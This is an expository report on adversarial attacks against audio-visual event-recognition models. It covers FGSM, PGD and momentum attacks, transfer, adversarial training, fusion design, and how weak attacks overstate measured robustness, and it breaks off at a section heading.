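# Audio-visual adversarial attacks as benchmarks for model robustness and robust training

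## Audio-visual models and how an attack tests them

An audio-visual model is a machine-learning model that uses both the sound and the picture of a video to make one prediction, such as the name of the event in the clip. Like other neural networks, it can fail when someone deliberately makes a slight change to its input, even if a person playing the clip would notice nothing wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an adversarial attack. To measure a model's robustness, they run an attack on a few thousand test clips and count how many the model still labels correctly. The result depends on the attack as well as the model, because a weak attack makes a vulnerable model look robust. Most attacks used on audio-visual models were first developed for single images, and in 2025 a group of researchers argued that the field needs stronger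 ones.

### From a clip to a label

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, built a model that classifies a six-second video clip, such as one of a barking dog, in three stages. Its input is the sound, as a waveform of 11,025 readings a second (66,150 numbers), and a single frame from the middle of the clip. A sound encoder with eight convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters along the input) reduces the waveform to a feature vector of 512 numbers. A picture encoder, the standard image network ResNet18 without its last layer, reduces the frame to another 512. A fusion layer combines the two vectors, and a final layer computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model labels the clip with the most probable class, such as "dog barking".

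Two simple kinds of fusion recur in this literature, sum and concatenation. Suppose the feature vectors are (2, 0, 1) for the sound and (1, 3, 0) for the picture. Fusion by sum adds them position by position and gives (3, 3, 1). Fusion by concatenation puts them end to end and gives (2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 0). After a sum, the final layer has to apply the same weights W to both streams, since W(f_a + f_v) = W f_a + W f_v, where f_a and f_v are the sound and picture features. After concatenation, it has separate weights for each stream and can, for instance, weight the picture heavily for one class and the sound for another. With a sum, the encoders can partly make up for the shared weights by learning to write their information into different positions of the vector, so we can't tell from the algebra alone which fusion is more robust.

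Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, write the same three-part structure as

F(x_v, x_a; θ) = f_u( f_v(x_v; θ_v), f_a(x_a; θ_a); θ_u )

Here x_a is the sound, x_v is the picture, and f_a, f_v and f_u now stand for the sound encoder, the picture encoder and the fusion network; θ contains all their parameters. They trained eight models, one for each combination of two sound encoders, two picture encoders and the two kinds of fusion. Their x_v is a series of frames, whereas Tian and Xu's model receives one frame per clip. It therefore has no information about how the picture changes over time, which limits what an attack on timing could do to it.

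The two-encoder layout is older than the work on attacks. Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Look, Listen and Learn*, trained a network to judge whether one video frame and one second of sound came from the same video. Their network also turned each stream into 512 numbers and concatenated them. They reasoned that violins rarely appear with the sound of barking, so a network that learns which sights and sounds go together must learn something about violins and dogs, without anyone labelling either.

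### Event recognition and its datasets

The usual test task is audio-visual event recognition, in which the model takes a short clip and chooses the event from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss L, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "dog barking" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. An attacker tries to raise the same loss.

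Kinetics-Sounds is one of two datasets that recur in this research. Arandjelović and Zisserman made it from Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips of human actions, by keeping 34 actions that one can plausibly both see and hear, such as playing the xylophone, shovelling snow and blowing one's nose. Their version had about 19,000 ten-second clips and was noisy. For example, music drowns out the bowling, and some snow-shovelling videos have unrelated soundtracks. Later copies are smaller. *Audiovisual SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2020) reports that some of the 34 classes had since disappeared from Kinetics, and Tian and Xu found that some of the videos were no longer online. Tian and Xu's copy has 15,516 clips in 27 classes. Zhang and colleagues also use 27 classes, and they give the size as "1,551,610 second video clips", which looks like "15,516 10-second video clips"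 with the numbers run together. Tian and Xu hold back a fifth of the clips for testing and Zhang and colleagues a tenth, so accuracy figures from different papers may not come from the same test clips.

MIT-MUSIC is cleaner and much smaller. *The Sound of Pixels* (2018) introduced it with 685 videos of musicians playing 11 instruments, 536 of them solos and 149 duets. Tian and Xu used the 520 solo videos they could obtain and tested on 104 of them, so each test video accounts for almost a percentage point of the score.

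Neither set has a class for barking dogs, but a third, the AVE dataset, does. *Audio-Visual Event Localization in Unconstrained Videos* (2018) introduced AVE with 4,143 videos in 28 categories, and Tian and Xu repeated their tests on it.

### What the attacker may change

An attack adds a perturbation to each stream, δ_a to the sound and δ_v to the picture, and looks for the pair that does the most harm within fixed limits. Both Tian and Xu and Zhang and colleagues state the problem in this form:

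maximise over δ_a and δ_v: L( F(x_v + δ_v, x_a + δ_a; θ), y )

subject to ‖δ_a‖ ≤ ε_a and ‖δ_v‖ ≤ ε_v

Here y is the correct label, and ε_a and ε_v are the perturbation budgets. The attack changes the clip but not the parameters θ. It is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

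The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a whole perturbation as one number. Most of the work discussed here uses the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. Take four pixels whose brightness is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation (+0.03, −0.01, 0, +0.02) has infinity norm 0.03, and so does one that shifts all four pixels by 0.03. A perturbation that shifts one pixel by 0.05 and leaves the others alone has infinity norm 0.05, so it exceeds a budget of 0.03 even though its total change is smaller. The attacker may therefore change every pixel, but none by more than the budget. For sound, the same rule applies to each reading of the waveform.

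In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation, based on simple arithmetic, for why such small changes matter. Suppose a model is only a weighted sum of the 66,150 sound readings, with weights of average size 0.01. Every reading is shifted by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift moves the output by about 0.0001 on average, and together they move it by about 6.6. With more readings, the effect on the output grows while the infinity norm of the perturbation stays the same. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and an attack they derived from it worked on a range of image classifiers.

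### FGSM, PGD and momentum

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives for every entry the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that entry rose a little. It keeps only the signs and moves every entry by the full budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

If the gradient at the four pixels above is (0.8, −0.1, 0.002, −3) and ε is 0.03, the signs are (+, −, +, −) and the new pixels are 0.53, 0.17, 0.83 and 0.37. The third pixel moves as far as the fourth, even though the loss hardly depends on it, because the infinity-norm limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one less would not let another move more. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a last step that clips any value outside the valid range.

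For an audio-visual model, Tian and Xu apply the FGSM formula separately to each stream, using ε_a and the audio gradient for the sound, and ε_v and the visual gradient for the picture. Both gradients come from the same loss, computed on the fused prediction, so the direction in which the sound changes depends on the picture. FGSM has no explicit term for timing or for the match between sound and picture.

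FGSM takes one step and relies on the loss being close to a straight slope over the whole distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its inventors designed it to be fast and not to find the best perturbation. The obvious improvement is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as projected gradient descent, PGD:

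xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any entry outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that began at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three upward steps. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel's value moves back, which cannot happen in a single-step attack. Papers also call the method iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues start from random points inside the budget, while the plain iterative form starts from the unaltered input and may use steps so small that the projection is never needed. Tian and Xu run PGD for ten steps. In a joint attack, each step starts from the sound and picture produced by the previous step.

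Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They noted that this does not rule out isolated points with higher loss that PGD misses. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), so the result may not hold for video clips with sound.

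The third method adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, observed that plain iteration follows the latest gradient greedily and can settle in a poor local maximum. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients, which starts at zero, and steps in the direction of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

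Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the running total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step; at μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM. If the scaled gradient at one pixel is +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 over three steps, I-FGSM raises the pixel's value twice and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, so the third step still raises the value. Dong and colleagues abbreviate the method MI-FGSM, and Tian and Xu call it MIM. Several later methods modify it. For example, NI-FGSM computes the gradient slightly ahead in the accumulated direction, according to *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022).

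### What the attacker knows

All three methods use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters, which the attacker has in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. The two main options in a black-box attack are to query the model many times and learn from its outputs, or to build adversarial examples on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that they work on the target. Transferability is how often examples made on the surrogate also fool other models. Dong and colleagues explain transfer by the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around the same data.

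An attack that is stronger against the surrogate can be weaker against other models. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on one image classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4. FGSM fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the other model 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time but the other model only 22.8% of the time, because the extra steps had fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate. Adding momentum kept the success rate on the surrogate at 100% and raised the transfer rate to 48.8%. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the attacker's assumed access to the model, and a claim that one attack is stronger than another means little without that assumption. Zhang and colleagues report mostly on transfer, using one of their eight models as the surrogate and the other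 seven as black boxes, though they test defences with white-box attacks.

Papers report the results of an attack as one of two figures. Robust accuracy, which Tian and Xu report, is the share of test clips that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate, which Zhang and colleagues report, is the share of attacked clips that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model labels 72 of 100 clips correctly before the attack but only 8 of those 72 under attack, and still gets the other 28 wrong. Its robust accuracy is 8%. The attack success rate is 92% of all the clips, or 89% (64 of 72) of those the model labelled correctly before the attack.

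### Training on attacked clips

The same attacks also serve as a remedy. In adversarial training a developer attacks the model throughout its training and updates the parameters on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues put this as a min-max problem, which for two streams reads

minimise over θ: the average over clips of [ maximum over δ_a, δ_v of L( F(x_v + δ_v, x_a + δ_a; θ), y ) ]

with δ_a and δ_v inside their budgets. The inner maximum is the attack from before. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss it lowers is the one at the attacked clip. In practice the two alternate: take a batch of clips, run the attack against the current parameters, update the parameters on the result, take the next batch. With a ten-step attack, each update needs ten extra passes forward and back through the network, so training costs roughly eleven times as much.

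Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version of adversarial training that needs little computation on handwritten digits. They generated the altered inputs with FGSM and gave altered and unaltered inputs equal weight in training. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reached more than 89% accuracy on digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on the small photographs.

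In the min-max form, if the inner maximum is small for a clip, no permitted perturbation of that clip can do much damage. This guarantee depends on the true maximum, but an attack finds only some perturbation, and the loss it reaches may be well below that maximum. Training against a weak attack therefore teaches the model to withstand that attack and perhaps little else. Testing with a weak attack can then overstate the model's robustness.

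### Two meanings of "single-modality attack"

The literature uses "single-modality attack" in two senses. Tian and Xu (2021) use it for an attack that changes only one of the two inputs, so that either ε_a or ε_v is zero, and they call an attack that changes both an audio-visual attack. Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it for a method, such as FGSM, that was designed for one kind of data. FGSM applied to both inputs is therefore an audio-visual attack in Tian and Xu's terms and an adapted single-modality attack in Zhang and colleagues' terms.

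In this report, a one-input attack changes either the audio or the visual stream, and a joint attack changes both. A generic attack applies a method like FGSM or PGD unchanged to each stream it attacks, while a purpose-built attack has an objective that uses the timing of the data or the relation between the streams. Tian and Xu tested one-input and joint attacks, all of them generic.

### The claim that the field lacks a benchmark

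Zhang and colleagues base their argument on the second of these distinctions. They list four earlier studies of audio-visual robustness, published between 2021 and 2023, and find that these mainly reused attacks from single-modality work. One of the four is by Tian and Xu, and Chenliang Xu is also an author of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. They see a remaining "critical need for powerful audio-visual adversarial attacks that can serve as benchmarks", both for the robustness of models and for the value of robust training. They argue that generic attacks don't use two properties of the data. An event such as barking unfolds over time, and it can be both seen and heard. They propose two attacks, one for each property.

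A survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, gives the complaint some support. Its table lists 25 adversarial attack methods, most of them against speech systems, and only Zhang and colleagues' method has its task labelled audio-visual. The table is selective, though, and omits Tian and Xu's study.

Dong and colleagues had already hoped in 2017 that their momentum attack would become a benchmark for image models. Both audio-visual papers went on to use it, Tian and Xu as one of their three attacks and Zhang and colleagues as a baseline to beat. It is not obvious that audio-visual models need a stronger attack. With full access, no defence and both streams open to change, Tian and Xu's momentum attack cut the model's accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds to less than 1%, which leaves a stronger attack almost nothing to gain. If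 purpose-built attacks have an advantage that matters, it has to appear where the model still classifies some inputs correctly under generic attacks: when the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, when the model has a defence, or when the limits on the perturbation are tighter.

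## What generic attacks found in audio-visual models

Four studies published between 2020 and 2022 ran FGSM, PGD or the momentum method against audio-visual models. Every model without a defence lost much of its accuracy, often when the attack changed only one stream. The studies also tried to determine which designs are more robust, but the evidence for this is thinner, and some of it comes from attacks that were not very strong.

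### Tian and Xu's three attacks

Tian and Xu attacked a model that receives six seconds of sound and one frame and fuses them by concatenation. Before any attack it labelled 72.42% of the 3,103 Kinetics-Sounds test clips correctly. They allowed a joint attack a budget of 0.06 for each stream, and a one-input attack twice as much, 0.12. The accuracy that remained was:

| Method | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
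|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.38% | 15.08% | 8.18% |
| PGD, ten steps | 6.22% | 1.90% | 0.77% |
| Momentum, ten steps | 3.87% | 1.55% | 0.32% |

The 0.32% in the last row is about ten clips, whereas random guessing among 27 equally common classes would score 3.7%. Results on the other two datasets were similar. On MIT-MUSIC, joint PGD and the joint momentum attack each left no videos correctly labelled. On AVE, the joint momentum attack left one of 402 clips correctly labelled, according to Tian and Xu's supplement.

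The choice of method matters most when the attack changes only the sound. FGSM leaves the model with nearly half of its original accuracy, while PGD with the same perturbation budget leaves it with less than a tenth.

### How a second input can lower robustness

When the momentum attack changed only the sound, the audio-visual model scored 3.87%, even though it still received the original frame. Tian and Xu's vision-only model scored 66.08% on the same task, and this attack cannot affect it because it has no sound input. Adding sound therefore raised the score by about six points on unaltered clips and lowered it by about 62 points under this attack.

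An attack on the sound alone can change the model's prediction because, after concatenation, the score for each class is the sum of a part from the sound and a part from the picture. Suppose that for a clip of a barking dog, the picture puts "dog barking" 3 points ahead of "playing guitar" and the sound puts it 1 point ahead, for a total lead of 4. If an attack changes the sound's contribution from +1 to −5, the total becomes −2 and the model predicts "playing guitar", even though the picture still contributes +3. Ordinary training does little to limit how much the sound can contribute, because in unaltered clips a strong signal from the sound is usually right.

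Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, proved that a fused model can be easier to break than a model that uses only the attacked input. In their proof, the sign of the total score decides between two classes, −1 and +1, and −1 is correct. The sound contributes −s, which favors the correct class, and the picture contributes +t, which favors the wrong one. If t is larger than s, the fused model is wrong before any attack. Otherwise the attacker only needs to raise the sound's contribution from −s to −t/2, so the total becomes −t/2 + t = t/2, which is positive. An audio-only model would still be correct at that point.

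With s = 3 and t = 2, raising the sound's part by just over 1 changes the fused model's prediction, while changing an audio-only model's prediction takes a rise of 3. If the picture had favoured the correct class by 2, changing the fused model's prediction would have taken a rise of 5. A clean second stream protects the model on clips where that stream is right and makes the attack easier where it is wrong. The proof covers only models that add the two parts together, and it assumes that each part is the same in the fused model as it would be alone, though joint training may change them.

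Whether the second input helps therefore depends on what one compares the model with. Tian and Xu's supplement gives the momentum attack at a budget of 0.06 for each stream it changes, and includes both single-input models. On Kinetics-Sounds the accuracies were:

| What the attack changes | Audio-visual model | Audio-only model | Vision-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.42% | 35.99% | 66.08% |
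| Sound | 11.18% | 0.10% | 66.08% |
| Picture | 9.63% | 35.99% | 5.77% |
| Both | 0.32% | 0.10% | 5.77% |

If the attacker can change only the picture, the audio-visual model does slightly better than the vision-only model, so the clean sound helps a little. If the attacker can change only the sound, the vision-only model does far better, because it doesn't use sound. The vision-only model also does better when the attacker can change both, though only the changes to the picture can affect it.

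Tian and Xu found one case in which the audio-visual model withstood a joint attack better than either single-input model. On MIT-MUSIC, under FGSM, it kept 15.38% accuracy (16 videos), against 11.54% (12 videos) for the vision-only model. The momentum attack reversed the order, leaving the audio-visual model at 0.00% and the vision-only model at 11.54%. It is odd that the vision-only model scored the same under both attacks, since on Kinetics-Sounds switching from FGSM to momentum cut its accuracy from 18.72% to 5.77%. One of the two identical figures may be a copying error, but the audio-visual model scored zero under momentum, so it could not have been ahead there.

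### The fusion ranking

Tian and Xu also asked whether the way a model combines its features affects its robustness. They compared sum and concatenation with three more elaborate methods. A gated sum turns each stream's features into values between 0 and 1, uses these values to scale the other stream's features, and adds the results. Gated concatenation does the same scaling but concatenates the results. FiLM uses the sound features to rescale and shift the picture features.

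Tian and Xu tested all five fusion methods on MIT-MUSIC with joint FGSM. Under attack, concatenation still classified 16 of the 104 test videos correctly (15.38%), compared with 14 for gated concatenation, 5 for the gated sum, and 4 each (3.85%) for the plain sum and FiLM. They concluded that concatenation is the most robust of the five, and that more interaction between sound and picture inside the fusion layer might weaken a model.

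The explanation fits their own scores poorly. Gated concatenation lets each stream rescale the other, yet it did much better than a plain sum, which involves no rescaling. The two better methods both keep the streams in separate positions of the fused vector.

The gap between 16 and 4 probably isn't due to the choice of test videos, since two equally robust models would differ by that much in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. The gap between 16 and 14 is too small to support a ranking. The ranking is also uncertain because Tian and Xu give only one score per method, and training the same design again from a different random start could shift that score by several videos.

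The comparison shows only how the five fusion methods respond to a single gradient step, which is a bigger problem than the number of videos. Under PGD at the same budgets, the concatenation model got all 104 videos wrong, so it can at best tie with the other four methods. The supplement gives formulas for all five but reports no PGD or momentum results for the other four, and it doesn't repeat the comparison on the much larger Kinetics-Sounds test set. A proper ranking would require running PGD at budgets small enough for the models to get some videos right.

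### One corrupted input among three

If a model has only two streams and they conflict, it has no majority to follow. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested models with three inputs and attacked one at a time, so that the clean inputs outnumbered the altered one.

Their closest test to audio-visual event recognition used EPIC-Kitchens, which has 39,596 first-person clips of people working in kitchens. The model has to label the action with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. It receives the frames, the optical flow (a map of motion between frames) and the sound as a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. The attack was ten-step PGD, with a budget of 8/256, or about 0.03, for the frames or the flow and 0.8 for the spectrogram.

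A model that concatenates the three sets of features named the whole action correctly in 30.2% of clips before the attack, and in 0.0% after the attack changed any one input. Its verb accuracy fell from 59.0% to 0.1% or 0.2%. A two-input model that never receives the frames scored 21.9% on whole actions, so when the attack changed only the frames, the two clean inputs still held most of the information that the three-input model needed.

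Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each input and averaged the models' scores. This failed just as badly, with 0.0% on whole actions whichever input they attacked. Averaging protects against one bad model only if no model can give an extreme score. If two models score the correct verb 2 points above a wrong one and the attacked model scores it 10 points below, the average puts the correct verb 2 points below.

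The other two tasks had different inputs and gave similar results. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, the model detects cars using a camera image and two depth maps. Its average precision, a score for finding the cars without false alarms, was 93.5 before the attack and between 1.6 and 14.3 after it, depending on which input was attacked. On CMU-MOSI, where the model classifies film reviewers' opinions as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 79.82% to 56.92% when the attack changed the sound and to 51.23% when it changed the video. Replacing one word per sentence lowered accuracy to 39.50%, which is worse than random guessing.

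Yang and colleagues also used EPIC-Kitchens to test how much of the model an attacker needs to know. They put a separate classifier on top of the pretrained encoder for one input, attacked that classifier, and gave the altered input to the three-input model together with the two clean ones. Action accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 0.4%, even though the attack used no information about the fusion layer or the other inputs. This is still some way from a black-box attack, because the classifier apparently sat on the same encoder as the target model. The result suggests that an attack can succeed without accounting for the interaction between inputs when the attacker knows the encoder and the model has no defence.

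However, a model can sometimes withstand an attack on one stream if the other is clean. Li and colleagues trained a model on a 34-class version of Kinetics-Sounds that scored 86.5% before the attack. Its score fell to 6.6% under 20-step PGD on the picture alone and to 5.0% under a joint attack, but it still scored 85.6% under an attack on the sound alone. Tian and Xu found nearly the opposite on their version of the dataset, where attacking the sound alone severely damaged performance.

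The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues' model relied almost entirely on the picture. Its video encoder processes many frames, while Tian and Xu's model uses only one, and Li and colleagues mention that sound alone does poorly on this dataset. The attacks also differed. Tian and Xu changed the waveform within an infinity-norm budget, while Li and colleagues changed a spectrogram within an ℓ₂ budget of 0.1. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the perturbation as a whole. A result for one stream therefore depends as much on the model's modality bias, its tendency to rely on one input and neglect the other, as on the dataset.

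The results were different on AudioSet, a set of about two million ten-second YouTube clips, each labelled with one or more of 527 kinds of sound event. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. For each kind of event, the model ranks all the test clips, and it scores higher if the clips that contain the event are near the top. mAP is the average of these scores over all kinds of event. The fused model of Li and colleagues scored 0.427 before the attack, 0.339 with the video attacked, 0.310 with the sound attacked and 0.182 with both attacked. Their audio-only model fell from 0.383 to 0.183 under attack, so the fused model lost its advantage when both of its inputs were attacked.

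### Where the streams meet

An earlier paper from the same group, *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), examines the stage at which the network merges the audio and visual streams. Its attack changes only the sound and is universal, meaning that a single perturbation, computed with PGD on the whole training set, is added to every test clip. This is harder for the attacker than tailoring a perturbation to each clip. The perturbation's ℓ₂ norm is limited to 0.3 on a spectrogram of 400 time steps by 64 frequency bands, or about 0.002 per entry if spread evenly.

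| Where the model combines the streams | mAP before attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At the spectrogram (early fusion) | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Middle of the network, first version | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Middle of the network, second version | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| At the two final predictions (late fusion) | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Models that combined the streams later were more robust. Yang and colleagues found the same with still images from action videos, giving a model two to five frames of a clip and attacking one of them. With five frames, performance fell from 70.9% to 22.5% in a model that joined the frames before the first layer, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% in one that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs. They argue that early fusion lets the altered frame influence how the network extracts features from the clean ones, whereas late fusion protects that extraction.

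This explanation is plausible, but it applies only when part of the input is clean. The 2020 study attacked only the sound, and Li and colleagues left attacks on the video to later work. If an attacker can change both streams, late fusion has no clean branch to protect, and neither study tested whether it keeps its advantage in that case. The late-fusion model in the 2020 study also had the most parameters, so the stage of fusion wasn't the only difference between the models.

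### Frequency, time and kind of sound

In their 2020 study, Li and colleagues also tested which frequencies are easiest to attack by restricting the perturbation to certain frequency bands. With a budget of 0.3, perturbing the lowest 20 bands reduced their audio-only model's mAP from 0.392 to 0.077, while perturbing the next 20 reduced it to 0.084 and the highest 24 to 0.121. They concluded that the model relies heavily on low frequencies and that what it learns from them is fragile. With an infinity-norm budget, the choice of bands made little difference.

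When the attack could change all 64 bands with the same total budget, the score was 0.104, so it did less damage than the attack confined to the lowest 20 bands. With a good search, the unrestricted attack should do at least as much damage, because it can use the same perturbation and leave the other 44 bands alone. Some of the gap might arise because PGD fits the perturbation on training clips and the score comes from test clips, but with two million clips this is unlikely to explain much. PGD seems to have stopped well short of the most harmful perturbation. If so, the scores under the full-spectrogram attack overstate the models' robustness. Li and colleagues used the same kind of full-spectrogram attack to compare the stages of fusion.

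To test whether position in time mattered, they confined the perturbation to the first or second half of the clip. The scores were nearly the same, 0.171 and 0.169, as one would expect on AudioSet, where an event can come anywhere in the ten seconds. The test doesn't measure whether the sound at one moment resembles the sound just before it, which is the kind of temporal structure that Zhang and colleagues later tried to exploit.

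The attack's effect also varied widely across the 527 kinds of event in the average. At the smaller budget of 0.1, average precision for change ringing (church bells rung in a changing order) fell from 86.5% to 0.2%. For speech it fell from 76.5% to 60.5%, and for a pure sine wave only from 42.2% to 41.6%. Li and colleagues noticed that kinds with many training clips, such as speech and music, were relatively robust.

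### What the objectives use and what they omit

All of these attacks, apart from the word replacement, follow the gradient of the loss, and in a joint attack the gradients for both streams come from the fused prediction. Take a model that concatenates the features and then applies one linear layer, as Tian and Xu's does. The gradients that reach the two encoders are

∂L/∂f_a = W_aᵀ (p − y)

∂L/∂f_v = W_vᵀ (p − y)

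Here W_a and W_v are the final layer's weights for the sound and picture features, p is the list of class probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each encoder then passes its gradient back to its own input.

Suppose a model classifies a clip of a dog and gives "dog barking", "playing guitar" and "playing drums" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then p − y is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so the attack lowers the score for the dog and raises the other two, the guitar three times as strongly as the drums. If a different video frame had changed the probabilities to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the same attack would have pushed the sound towards drums.

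Some fusion layers connect the streams more directly. Tian and Xu also attacked a model that compares the sound features with the features of each region of the frame and gives more weight to regions that match. In their examples, which include someone playing the cello, changing the sound alone shifted the weight away from the source of the sound, although the attack used only the classification loss. They show selected frames and give no success rate.

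So generic attacks use the interaction between the streams to the extent that it affects the predicted class. But their loss has no term for agreement, so it doesn't reward contradiction between the sound and the picture for its own sake. In the example above, both encoders receive the same list, (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so the attack pushes both streams towards the guitar. Making them suggest different things would help the attack only if it raised the loss. Tian and Xu compare the sound features with the picture features, and Yang and colleagues look for an input that is inconsistent with the rest, but both do this in their defences, not their attacks.

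The objective also leaves out timing. An infinity-norm budget limits each pixel of each frame separately, and an ℓ₂ budget limits only the overall size of the perturbation. Neither the budgets nor the loss relate the perturbation of one frame to that of the next. The attack may therefore change two almost identical neighbouring frames in unrelated ways, each fitted to small details of how the model processes that frame. Unlike Tian and Xu's single-frame model, the models of Yang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues process video over time, but the attacks on them used the same kind of loss.

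Adding the missing terms would not necessarily make an attack stronger. An attacker with full access to the model is trying to raise the loss, and a term for timing or agreement can't increase the highest loss possible within the budget. It can only change which perturbation the search finds, which is useful if plain PGD gets stuck, as it seems to have done in the frequency experiment. The terms could also help an attacker who has only a surrogate. A perturbation that works across neighbouring frames, or that disturbs a match between sound and picture that most models rely on, may depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities and so transfer better.

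## Why a weak attack overstates robustness

When PGD fails to find the most harmful perturbation, the model's robustness score is too high. The error is always in that direction, and it can be large. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used better attacks to show that dozens of published robustness figures for image classifiers were too high. Audio-visual models seem not to have been re-tested on that scale, so the image results are the best available guide to how far stronger attacks might lower their scores.

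### Upper and lower bounds

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard for the usual norms, even for a single-layer network, so no known method can do it efficiently for large models.

An attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations. If one of them changes the model's prediction for a clip, the altered clip proves that the model is vulnerable to it. If none does, the clip counts as correct, even though a perturbation the attack didn't try might have worked. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower.

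A lower bound has to come from a proof. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular input, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. This gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

An input without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof method may be too crude to show it. Croce and colleagues note that the accuracy certificates can prove is often far below the true accuracy, especially when the model was not trained for certification. Certified training exists for audio-visual models too, but most results in the field come from attacks alone.

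Accuracy under attack, the upper bound, is occasionally close to certified accuracy, the lower bound. One classifier of handwritten digits has a certified accuracy of 93.32% when each pixel may change by up to 0.3, and its developers reported 96.38% under attack. The attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered this to 93.96%, which narrowed the range for the true value from about three percentage points to 0.64. Without a certificate, the lower bound is zero, so 45% accuracy under attack means only that the true figure is between 0 and 45%.

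Combining the results of several attacks can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose two attacks each leave 50 of 100 clips correctly labelled, but only 30 clips withstand both. Robust accuracy is then at most 30%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore recommends counting an input as correct only if it withstands every attack tried.

### An invented example of a reversed ranking

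If every weak attack overstated robustness by the same amount, it would still rank models correctly. Here is an invented example in which it doesn't. Two defences, A and B, are tested on the same 100 clips at the same budget:

| | Weak attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60 correct | 20 correct |
| Defence B | 50 correct | 45 correct |

Model A leads by 10 clips under the weak attack, but model B leads by 25 under the stronger one. Both attacks give valid upper bounds on robustness, but the weak attack's figure for A is at least 40 clips too high.

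Model A might appear so much more robust under the weak attack if it rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the frame. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5, and a very small change leaves it at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD gets no direction for its next step. But raising the pixel by 0.02 makes it round to 0.6, so a permitted perturbation can still change the prediction. An attacker can find that perturbation by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient.

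B's lead isn't final either. The stronger attack shows that A keeps at most 20 clips, but a third attack might reduce B to 10.

### Defences that disrupted the gradient

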